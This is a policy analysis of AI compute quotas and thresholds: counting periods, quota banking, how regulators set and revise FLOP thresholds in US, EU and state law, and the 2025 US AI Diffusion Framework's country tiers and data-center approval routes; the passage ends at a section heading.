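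Long contracts also create a problem when a new quota takes effect. A customer with a three-year contract may have promised to pay for chips that it can no longer use, and its provider may have borrowed money to buy them. Regulators therefore have to specify whether existing contracts are exempt, and for how long. Exempting each contract until it ends would be fair to both parties, but it would encourage customers to sign long contracts as soon as they heard that a quota was coming.

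### How long training runs last

If the period is shorter than a training run, a developer can spread the run over several periods and stay within the limit in each. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A monthly limit would have split that run across at least three periods. A calendar-year limit can also split such a run, since a 90-day run that starts on November 17 has 45 days in each year.

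Training runs for notable models have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts recent growth at a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, frontier runs could last a full year by around 2029, though the 90% confidence interval extends from 2026 to 2036.

Developers have an economic reason to stop training before then. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can sometimes overtake one that started earlier with worse chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months not worthwhile, and that frontier training runs will reach this length by around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

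These figures support a rolling window of at least 12 months for limits on large-scale training. That would cover a whole nine-month run and leave some margin if runs became longer. A three-month window would have roughly matched the length of the GPT-4 run but would cover only a third of a nine-month run.

The nine-month figure, however, describes developers who can wait and then buy better chips. If export controls prevent a developer from getting better chips, it gains less by waiting and may find it worthwhile to train for 15 or 18 months on the chips it has. Better training methods would still give it some reason to wait. The developers a quota is meant to restrict could therefore be the most likely to train for longer than a 12-month counting period.

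A limit per training run avoids the problem because the count continues until the model is finished. The 2025 framework's threshold of 10^26 operations for trained models worked this way. The count included later fine-tuning and had no end date, so a developer could not reset the total by pausing for a year.

A per-run limit also leaves out most of the work that AI developers do. Epoch AI found that at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for a minority of the compute spent on research and development. The sample is small, but the companies differ considerably in size and business model. If a government cares about a rival's total research capacity, it needs a yearly or capacity limit, either in addition to a per-run limit or instead of one.

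### Saving and borrowing quota

A customer that has not used its whole quota by December 31 may want to carry the rest into the next year. If the rule does not allow this, the customer has a reason to use up its remaining hours on unimportant work. Another customer may run out in October and ask to borrow from next year's quota. Both requests arise mainly because calendar periods have a fixed end. Under a rolling window, unused hours do not expire on a particular date, so customers have little reason to save them.

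Under the US Acid Rain Program, an emissions trading program that began limiting sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1995, each allowance permits its owner to emit one ton in a stated year or any later one, so companies can save allowances but can't use them early. Companies had saved more than 11 million by the end of 1999, just before the limits became tighter. In 2000 they legally emitted about 11.2 million tons, although the government had issued allowances for only about 10 million tons for that year.

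That was reasonable for air pollution because the companies had polluted less in the earlier years. But a developer can combine saved compute into a single large training run. If a company saved its entire yearly quota of 1.2 million H100-hours for three years, it could use 4.8 million in the fourth. That would be 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the yearly limit was meant to allow.

The saved hours would also become more valuable over time, whereas a ton of sulfur dioxide does not become more harmful if a company waits to emit it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, an hour saved for three years can do as much as 27 hours could have done at the start.

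Letting a customer borrow from a later period's quota gives it compute sooner, which defeats the purpose of a quota meant to slow a rival down. Borrowing also relies on the customer using less later. A customer that uses two years' quota in January could switch providers, or close the subsidiary that borrowed the hours, before the second year begins, and the government might never get the promised reduction.

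Letting customers save a small share of their quota for later does little harm. With a calendar-year quota of 1.2 million hours, a rule could let customers save up to 10%, or 120,000 hours, for use within the next 12 months. This would weaken the incentive to waste hours in December, and no customer could use more than 1.32 million hours in a calendar year. Allowing larger savings makes more sense when the government wants to limit the world's total compute, as in schemes with tradable permits, because total use over several years then matters more than any one company's peak use.

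## Setting the number and keeping it current

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, its main reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of any known model. xAI released Grok-3 sixteen months later, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. According to two forecasts from 2025, roughly 24 to 30 models would pass 10^26 by the end of 2026. Anyone who writes a number into a compute rule therefore also has to decide who will change it, how often and in which direction.

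### A method for choosing the number

Legislators have mostly picked round powers of ten. A number that a regulator can defend takes more work. Suppose a government wants cloud providers to report any customer that rents enough chips to train a very large model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Name the activity. Here it is training, in nine months or less, a model of the kind that takes 10^26 FLOP today. (Epoch AI thinks longer runs are not worthwhile.)
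2. Estimate the compute the activity needs now. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP in 270 days takes about 10,800 H100s, or 171 million TPP.
3. Leave a margin. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, 3,600 H100s will be enough in a year's time. The customer might also divide those chips among three providers, each of which would see only 1,200, or 19 million TPP.
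4. Count the legitimate users above the line.
5. Set a review date. The margin in step 3 covers one year of progress, so a new number has to take effect within a year.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. A customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic needs only half as many chips. If the government reviews the number every two years instead of every year, it has to allow for a ninefold gain in efficiency, and the threshold drops to about 400 H100s. The allowance for several providers is unnecessary if an agency adds up all their reports. The threshold could then rise from 19 million to 57 million TPP with the same protection, and customers between those two figures would have no forms to fill in.

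After step 4, the rule-writer often has to return to step 3. Epoch AI estimates that the world had between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so at most about 10,000 to 13,000 users could have had 1,200 each. The true number was much lower because a few companies hold much of the total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta had very roughly half of the world's supply, which left enough for some 5,000 users of the minimum size. An agency could probably handle 5,000 short reports a year, but 5,000 license applications would overwhelm one as short of staff as BIS. Such an agency would have to review the limit more often, so that the limit needs a smaller margin, or choose a lighter consequence.

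### The numbers in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Export controls on the trained model | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
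| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Obligations in force since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | Publish safety protocols and report critical incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as California's | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

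The US and EU thresholds reflect different views about which models deserve attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sorts thresholds by their position relative to the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day. The US order's 10^26 was above the frontier, so it covered only future models, whose capabilities are the hardest to predict. The EU's 10^25 was at the frontier in 2024 and already covered models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A threshold of 10^24 would have been more cautious still, but many developers would have had to do paperwork for models that later turned out to be harmless.

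In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its number of users.

California and New York count the compute for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, and both reserve some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law originally covered models whose compute had cost more than $100 million, along with any model a developer had distilled from one of them. (Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another.) Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*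 (2026) reports that the legislature has since removed both provisions.

Removing the cost test probably made the law last longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $30 million in three years, so the cost test would have exempted it even though it used the same number of operations. Removing the distillation provision had the opposite effect, because a company can now distill a covered model into a small one that the law doesn't cover.

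Illinois has passed a similar law, which also requires large developers to get an annual independent audit, according to KPMG. All these state laws could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to limit state regulation of AI. Both federal rules in the table are gone, so a successful challenge could leave the United States with no 10^26 threshold.

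### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's list of very large models, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude is speculative. Another 22 might have passed 10^25, but Epoch AI could not tell. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from the chips used, training time or test scores.

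For later dates there are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute that developers would spend on training, divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, and counted how many would pass each line. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Models released by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
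|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar figures for 10^26, with about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slow scenario for 2030 gives 61 models and its fast scenario gives 528. Because both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database and date from the spring of 2025, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Both also count only public models that are notable in some way, such as being widely used or expensive to train.

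The number of models a law covers may also differ from these totals. The EU does not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, for example, but it may regulate companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Even so, on both forecasts, a regulator with a fixed threshold should expect several times as much work within a few years. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and ask less of the developers of lower-risk models, or exclude some models from the rules.

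### Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning

The rising count matters more because the meaning of passing 10^26 changes as developers find ways to get more from each operation. Besides gradual improvements in algorithms, they can use two shortcuts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of ways to control AI hardware, notes that distillation gives a developer a comparable model for substantially less compute, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

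Other people can also soon get similar capabilities by downloading a model instead of training one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found a wider gap of six to seven months in skills related to hacking. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A limit on training compute can delay a capability, but these figures suggest it cannot keep the capability scarce for long once some developers are free to build it and release the model.

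The fastest measured change is in the price of using AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

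The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye think companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributed about threefold to better algorithms. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so use more tokens per task. The estimates are also fragile. When Zhu left out tests whose answers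 might have leaked into the models' training data, the yearly price change moved by a factor of 1.6, though the ranking of the models barely changed.

### What a 13-fold fall in price does to a cap

The effect of falling prices on a cap depends on the cap's unit. If a government limits a customer to $1 million of AI use a year and prices fall 13-fold each year, the customer can do 13 times as much work after one year and 169 times as much after two.

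A cap in TPP loosens more slowly, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, and TPP already takes account of faster hardware. Dividing 13 by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar leaves a factor of about 8.7. Even that is probably too high, since companies that accept lower profits save their customers money without saving any compute. Treating Zhu's index in the same way gives a factor of 1.4. The table compares how much work a customer could do within a fixed limit of 12,000,000 TPP, with today's amount set at 1:

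| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, without cheaper chips | 8.7 | 8.7 | 76 | 660 |
| *The Price of Progress*, better algorithms only | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Zhu, without cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

On the highest estimate, 758 H100s could do work three years from now that would take about 500,000 today. To offset that, the government would have to cut the limit to 18,000 TPP, or roughly one H100, which no government could administer. The estimate is also unreliable beyond the first year or two, because the gains slow as a capability ages. But even on the lowest estimate, the amount of work possible under a fixed cap nearly doubles in two years.

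Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of running models, and the compute needed to train a model need not fall at the same rate. Developers can often make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer instead trains a model half the size on 30 trillion tokens, and the extra data makes up for the smaller size. The second model costs about half as much to run but takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 50% more than the first.

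Distillation can mislead in the same way. The small model takes little compute to train and run, but someone had to train a large one first. For a threshold on training runs, the threefold yearly trend that Scher and colleagues cite is therefore a much better starting point than the 13-fold fall in price. The margin in the worked example also uses the threefold figure.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

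The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker made a broader case against compute thresholds in 2024, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If so, a threshold covers large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones, and a number fixed in law soon becomes out of date.

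Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it, as Pistillo and colleagues do, because a developer can estimate it before training. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until after training, or count its users until after release. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, since a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Size is a reasonable way to choose which platforms to examine, even though it does not prove that a platform is harmful.

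They also think Hooker misjudged what the thresholds do, which is mainly to select models for testing. A developer might have to take some precautions at first, but could drop them if its model proved safe. This defense works well for thresholds that trigger a report or a test, but neither side offers much support for a fixed limit that developers may not exceed.

Several later developments support Hooker. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because they doubted that later improvements could make up for several generations of larger training runs. DeepSeek's large gains in mathematics from a little post-training suggest they were too confident. Conversely, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals like GPT-5. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025)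 points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if its user runs it with enough inference compute.

Other evidence suggests that training compute and test scores are closely related. Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores alone, and for models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a small error for a quantity that varies by factors of thousands. But the method works only among models of similar efficiency. It put the unusually efficient DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute, and Epoch AI did not use it for models that reason at length before answering.

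On balance, Heim and Koessler are right that compute is still the most practical first filter, since nothing else is available so early, but Hooker is also right that a hard-coded number will not stay accurate. The states' $500 million revenue test helps spare small companies, but it could also spare a developer that has billions from investors and no product to sell.

The dispute matters less for quotas that aim to keep a rival state behind. A government with that aim wants to limit compute itself, so the compute total doesn't have to predict the risk of each model.

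### Which way the number should move

It isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies above the line, both of which are reasons to raise it. The answer depends on what the government wants to hold constant:

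| What stays the same | Change per year | A threshold of 10^26 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The number | None | 10^26 |
| The cost of a training run at the threshold | × 1.49 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| The ratio to the largest training run | × 5 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| The capability of a model at the threshold | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The factor of 5 is Epoch AI's estimate of the annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. After three years, the highest threshold in the table is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

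A government that wants to stop dangerous training has to keep lowering the threshold, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when larger ones appear. But eventually the threshold would be so low that officials could no longer find everyone who exceeded it.

A rising threshold makes more sense than a fixed one for a government that wants to keep a rival behind. Suppose the government limits the rival's training runs to a tenth of the size of the largest run anywhere. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the rival reaches each size about 17 months after the leader. A fixed limit would put the rival further behind every year, but it would also give the rival a growing reason to build its own chips.

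### Ways to revise the number

One option is automatic escalation, in which the law contains a formula such as "multiply by 1.49 every January". Companies know the number years in advance, and nobody can lobby an official to change it. But the formula may be wrong. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a government had set a capacity limit at the end of 2023 and raised it sixfold a year to keep pace, the limit would have been 36 times as high after two years, while the computing power sold each quarter would have grown only about sixfold. The limit would have become nearly six times looser than intended.

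Another option is to let an agency set the number. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold, and New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write rules under the RAISE Act. An agency can respond to surprises like DeepSeek's, which no formula would have predicted. It can also act quickly, as BIS did when it changed its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2026. But companies cannot plan around a number that depends on who runs the agency, and the old number stays in force if officials are busy or the industry persuades them to wait.

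The AI Act gives the Commission some direction by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the 10^25 FLOP threshold should rise as the frontier advances. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 50 times the threshold, so on Heim and Koessler's reading the threshold is now too low.

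A third approach ties the threshold to the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Their median forecasts are that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. The count may be less steady than those medians, because the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. When they tested their method on 2021, it gave a median of 9 models, but the actual number was 19.

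A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute can rise abruptly. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP three months later, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and a rival planning a run of 9 × 10^26 would no longer have to report it, even though that run would exceed the previous record. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers have commercial reasons to hide. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out, a rule that is less sensitive to a single huge run. Under such a rule, however, a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify.

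A regulator could reduce these problems by combining the approaches. For a reporting rule, the threshold could follow the frontier up to a ceiling that only the agency can raise, after it has tested models of that size and found them safe. One company's huge run would then not release everyone else from the rule. For a capacity limit on a rival, it would be better for the agency to set the number every year. If officials miss the review date, a formula would set it until they publish a new one.

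## Quotas by country: the US tier system of 2025

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set compute quotas for about 150 countries. It is still the only attempt to set such quotas for most of the world. The framework required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees depending on the country. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the government dropped the framework on May 13.

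### The three tiers

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and analysts call tiers:

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 partners | About 150 other countries | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau |
| License for data center chips | Not needed by companies based in the tier | Needed, except for small orders and approved data centers | Needed |
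| How BIS would review applications | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval until the country used up its quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | None | 790,000,000 TPP | No allowance |

Twelve of the 18 partners were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States.

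A company could buy chips without a license only if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all in top-tier countries. The French subsidiary of an Indian company would therefore have needed a license for chips that a French-owned company could buy without one.

Top-tier buyers had no limit, but each had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, and not to rent them to such companies for training models above 10^26 operations, unless BIS gave permission. The exporter had to send this certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, and the buyer could keep buying past that threshold.

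The middle tier contained every country that was neither a chosen partner nor under embargo. CSIS points out that this grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. BIS kept its existing strict policy for the bottom tier, which also covered companies from those countries when they bought chips elsewhere.

### What counted against a country's quota

The middle-tier quota of 790,000,000 TPP equaled about 49,900 H100s or 21,900 B200s. It was a single three-year total, so a country that used all of it in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. BIS would normally have approved applications until the quota ran out, then applied a "policy of denial", a stricter standard than the presumption of denial it used for China.

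A government could raise its country's quota by up to 100% if it gave the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The maximum would have been 1,580,000,000 TPP, or about 99,800 H100s. BIS left the list of countries with such arrangements blank when it published the rule. A company that wanted more chips than the quota allowed could start the process by naming officials in the relevant government for BIS to contact.

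Several kinds of chips did not use up the quota:

- chips that arrived before 2025
- chips for approved data centers, which had separate limits
- small orders within the yearly allowance for each customer
- chips that a company was developing, making or storing before sending them on to a customer
- most chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centers, because these needed no license

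BIS described the quota as a limit on installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country was supposed to stop counting. But it planned to measure each country's total by adding up the licenses it had granted, which do not show whether a chip still works. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, complained that replacing a broken chip could use up quota a second time.

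The starting date for counting exports was also unclear. The rule's introduction counted them from January 13, 2025, when the rule took effect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave January 1. Many middle-tier buyers needed no license until May 15, so a total based on licenses would have left out their purchases before then. A company that expected its country's quota to run out had four months to stockpile.

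A more serious ambiguity concerned American companies building abroad. One clause gave a presumption of approval to any company based in the top tier, while another applied the country quota to any export into a middle-tier country. Both clauses covered an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia. The public guidance stated that licensed chips would count against the host country's quota unless the company had special approval, but it did not explain how the company's application would be treated once the quota was used up.

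### The two routes for approved data centers

Companies that wanted many chips could apply to become "validated end users", meaning that BIS had vetted them in advance and they no longer needed a license for each shipment. The framework had two versions of this status.

A company based in the top tier could become a universal validated end user. A single approval let it build data centers anywhere outside the countries of concern, with no fixed limit on TPP. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited how the company could divide its chips between countries:

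- No more than 25% of its AI computing power could be outside the top tier.
- No more than 7% could be in any one middle-tier country.
- If it was an American company, no more than 50% could be outside the United States.

The other version, national validated end user, was open to companies from the middle tier as well. Each approval covered one country, and the company had a limit there that rose over time:

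| Period | Limit for one company in one country (TPP) | H100s | Compared with the whole country's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 times |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 times |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 5.4 times |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 6.4 times |

The "country quota" capped only the chips that unapproved companies could obtain in a country. Approved companies each had their own limit, and several could operate in the same country. Ten of them could have held 3.2 million H100s by 2027 in a country whose quota was 50,000. BIS wrote that it hoped the quota would encourage companies to seek approval.

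Approval came with 19 sets of conditions. An applicant had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and could have no ties to the military or intelligence services of a country of concern. An outside assessor had to audit the security of its data centers every year. The server areas could not have windows, and the data centers needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The applicant had to report the chips at each facility twice a year. It needed permission to train a model above 10^26 operations in countries outside the top tier, although it could run models there for customers.

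The documents were inconsistent about whether a national applicant's government also had to reach an arrangement with the United States. The list of conditions required it, while the main regulation stated only that the United States might seek assurances first.

### A project with 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer wants to install 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, a middle-tier country. The project needs 1,583,200,000 TPP.

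| Route | Limit that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses | 790,000,000 TPP for the whole country | 49,900 chips, with nothing left for anyone else |
| Ordinary licenses after a full doubling | 1,580,000,000 TPP for the whole country | About 99,800 chips, with nothing left for anyone else |
| National validated end user | A company limit that rises each quarter | 40,000 chips in early 2025 and all 100,000 from January 2026 |
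| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own chips worldwide | All 100,000, if the company owns at least 1.43 million |

With ordinary licenses, the developer can get only about half the chips the project needs unless the Malaysian government has an arrangement with the United States. Even if the quota is doubled, the project will be about 200 chips short, though the developer could buy those under the exception for small orders. Every other unapproved company in Malaysia would then be limited to small orders until 2028.

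As a national validated end user, a Malaysian company could build the whole project without using any of the country's quota. At the end of 2025 it would be about 45 chips short, and the higher limit in January would cover the rest. The main obstacle is approval. CSIS notes that data center owners usually borrow heavily, so they must make loan payments while four US government departments review the application. CSIS expected many owners to lease their buildings to American cloud companies instead.

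BIS aimed to decide on an American cloud company's complete universal application within 30 days, but the company could place no more than 7% of its chips in Malaysia. To place 100,000 there, it would have needed 1.43 million worldwide (100,000 ÷ 0.07). Epoch AI estimated the world total at the end of 2025 at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, so the company would have needed about a tenth of all AI computing power. A smaller cloud company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia. This supports the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the universal route would concentrate the market in a few large companies.

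The 25% ceiling would also have forced companies to choose between countries. A company that reached the 7% limit in three middle-tier countries would have had only 4% left for all the others.

### How BIS justified the numbers

BIS explained the company limits better than the country quota. It studied how large a cluster developers would need to train the biggest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow, then set the limits about 12 months behind the projected growth. The limits appear to be round numbers of chips converted into TPP. At 15,825 TPP per H100, slightly below the datasheet value, the limit starts at exactly 40,000 chips and rises by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter.

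BIS wanted the country quota of 790,000,000 TPP to let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier, but it didn't show how it calculated the number. The quota fit that purpose poorly at the beginning of the period, because a country that put all of it into one cluster of 49,900 H100s could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. That was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models when BIS published the rule. In practice, many buyers would have shared the quota, and few governments could have gathered all the chips in one place.

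By 2027 the same quota would have been much more restrictive relative to the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, matching them takes 25 times as much compute after two years. Chips that could have matched the frontier of January 2025 in about a month would then need about two years. The quota could therefore have been too loose in its first year and tighter than necessary in its third. The company limits partly avoided this problem because they rose eightfold over the period.

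A country with a fixed quota falls behind because others keep adding computing power, which would happen even if chips never improved. CSIS instead describes the quota as shrinking because chips improve, and calculates that the allowance of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 B200s and even fewer later chips. This is only partly right, because the total processing performance (TPP) allowed is the same whichever chips the country imports.

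### The case for the framework

BIS argued that controls on a short list of countries were too easy to evade. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no license was required. With a worldwide license requirement, officials could see where large numbers of chips were going and attach conditions before the chips left. BIS also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of AI models before the ability to build them spread.

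The framework placed no new limits on middle-tier users' access to the best American models over the internet. For some countries, the rule was also an improvement. CSIS points to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had needed a license for any advanced chip. Under the rule, they would have had a known quota, a presumption of approval and an exception for small orders.

The average American company could have met the 50% and 25% limits on approved companies without moving any capacity. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, show that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters was in the top tier. The limits mattered more for companies with unusual plans, such as Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% limit.

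CSIS also argues that countries wanting many chips would have had to rely on American cloud companies or remove Chinese equipment from their own data centers. Either choice would have tied them more closely to American technology and made switching later expensive. This would have given the United States leverage, but only while middle-tier countries had no good alternative.

### Allies in the middle tier

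BIS split both the European Union and NATO between the top and middle tiers. The top tier included 10 of the EU's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32. The rest were in the middle tier, including Poland, Czechia and the three Baltic states. (The Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of "more than twenty" NATO members in the middle tier is slightly too high; there were 19.) A company moving chips from its German data center to its Polish one would have needed US authorization, even though goods normally move freely within the EU.

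CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent this "bitterly", since they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also suggested that they may have been excluded because even a friendly government can have too few export-control officers to stop smugglers, and some countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia had a reputation as diversion risks. That is a reasonable ground for treating an ally differently, but BIS did not publish an assessment of each country, so the Polish government could not tell what it needed to fix.

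The association proposed using country groups already in US export rules, particularly those for low-risk countries. Exporters know these groups, and using them would have avoided a new ranking of allies. But the older groups served other purposes, and a country that is safe for ordinary exports may still be a weak point for AI chips. CSIS preferred to add a tier between the top and middle ones, with higher quotas and quicker approvals for countries that agreed to enforce the controls better.

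### One number for every country

Luxembourg and India would have received the same quota, as the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out, even though India has about 2,000 times as many people.

The quota would have covered only a small part of the AI data center capacity planned in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis projected that the country's data centers would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to advanced Nvidia chips. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, Malaysia's entire quota would use about 70 megawatts. That is about 4% of the capacity suited to those chips, and approved companies would have had to fill the rest.

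But the same figures also support BIS's argument. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about nine times the capacity the quota could fill. Basing quotas on planned data centers would have given Malaysia the most generous one in the middle tier, largely because Chinese companies wanted to rent there. It would also have rewarded governments for announcing projects they might never build.

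A quota based on population would not have worked well either, because a country's population has little to do with how many chips its companies can use or how well its officials can protect those chips. The flat quota was at least simple and hard to lobby against. Large countries could also ask for their quota to be doubled or rely on approved companies, so the harm from a flat quota would have depended mainly on how quickly BIS granted those approvals.

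The association also warned that a single large cloud company could apply early and take a country's entire quota, leaving nothing for its competitors. BIS had partly anticipated this by requiring applicants to include a purchase order for the chips and by setting licenses to expire, usually after a year. But the purchase order could be conditional on getting the license, so a company risked little by ordering more than it needed. A limit on each applicant's share of the quota would have addressed the problem more directly.

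### Missing consultation and disputed data

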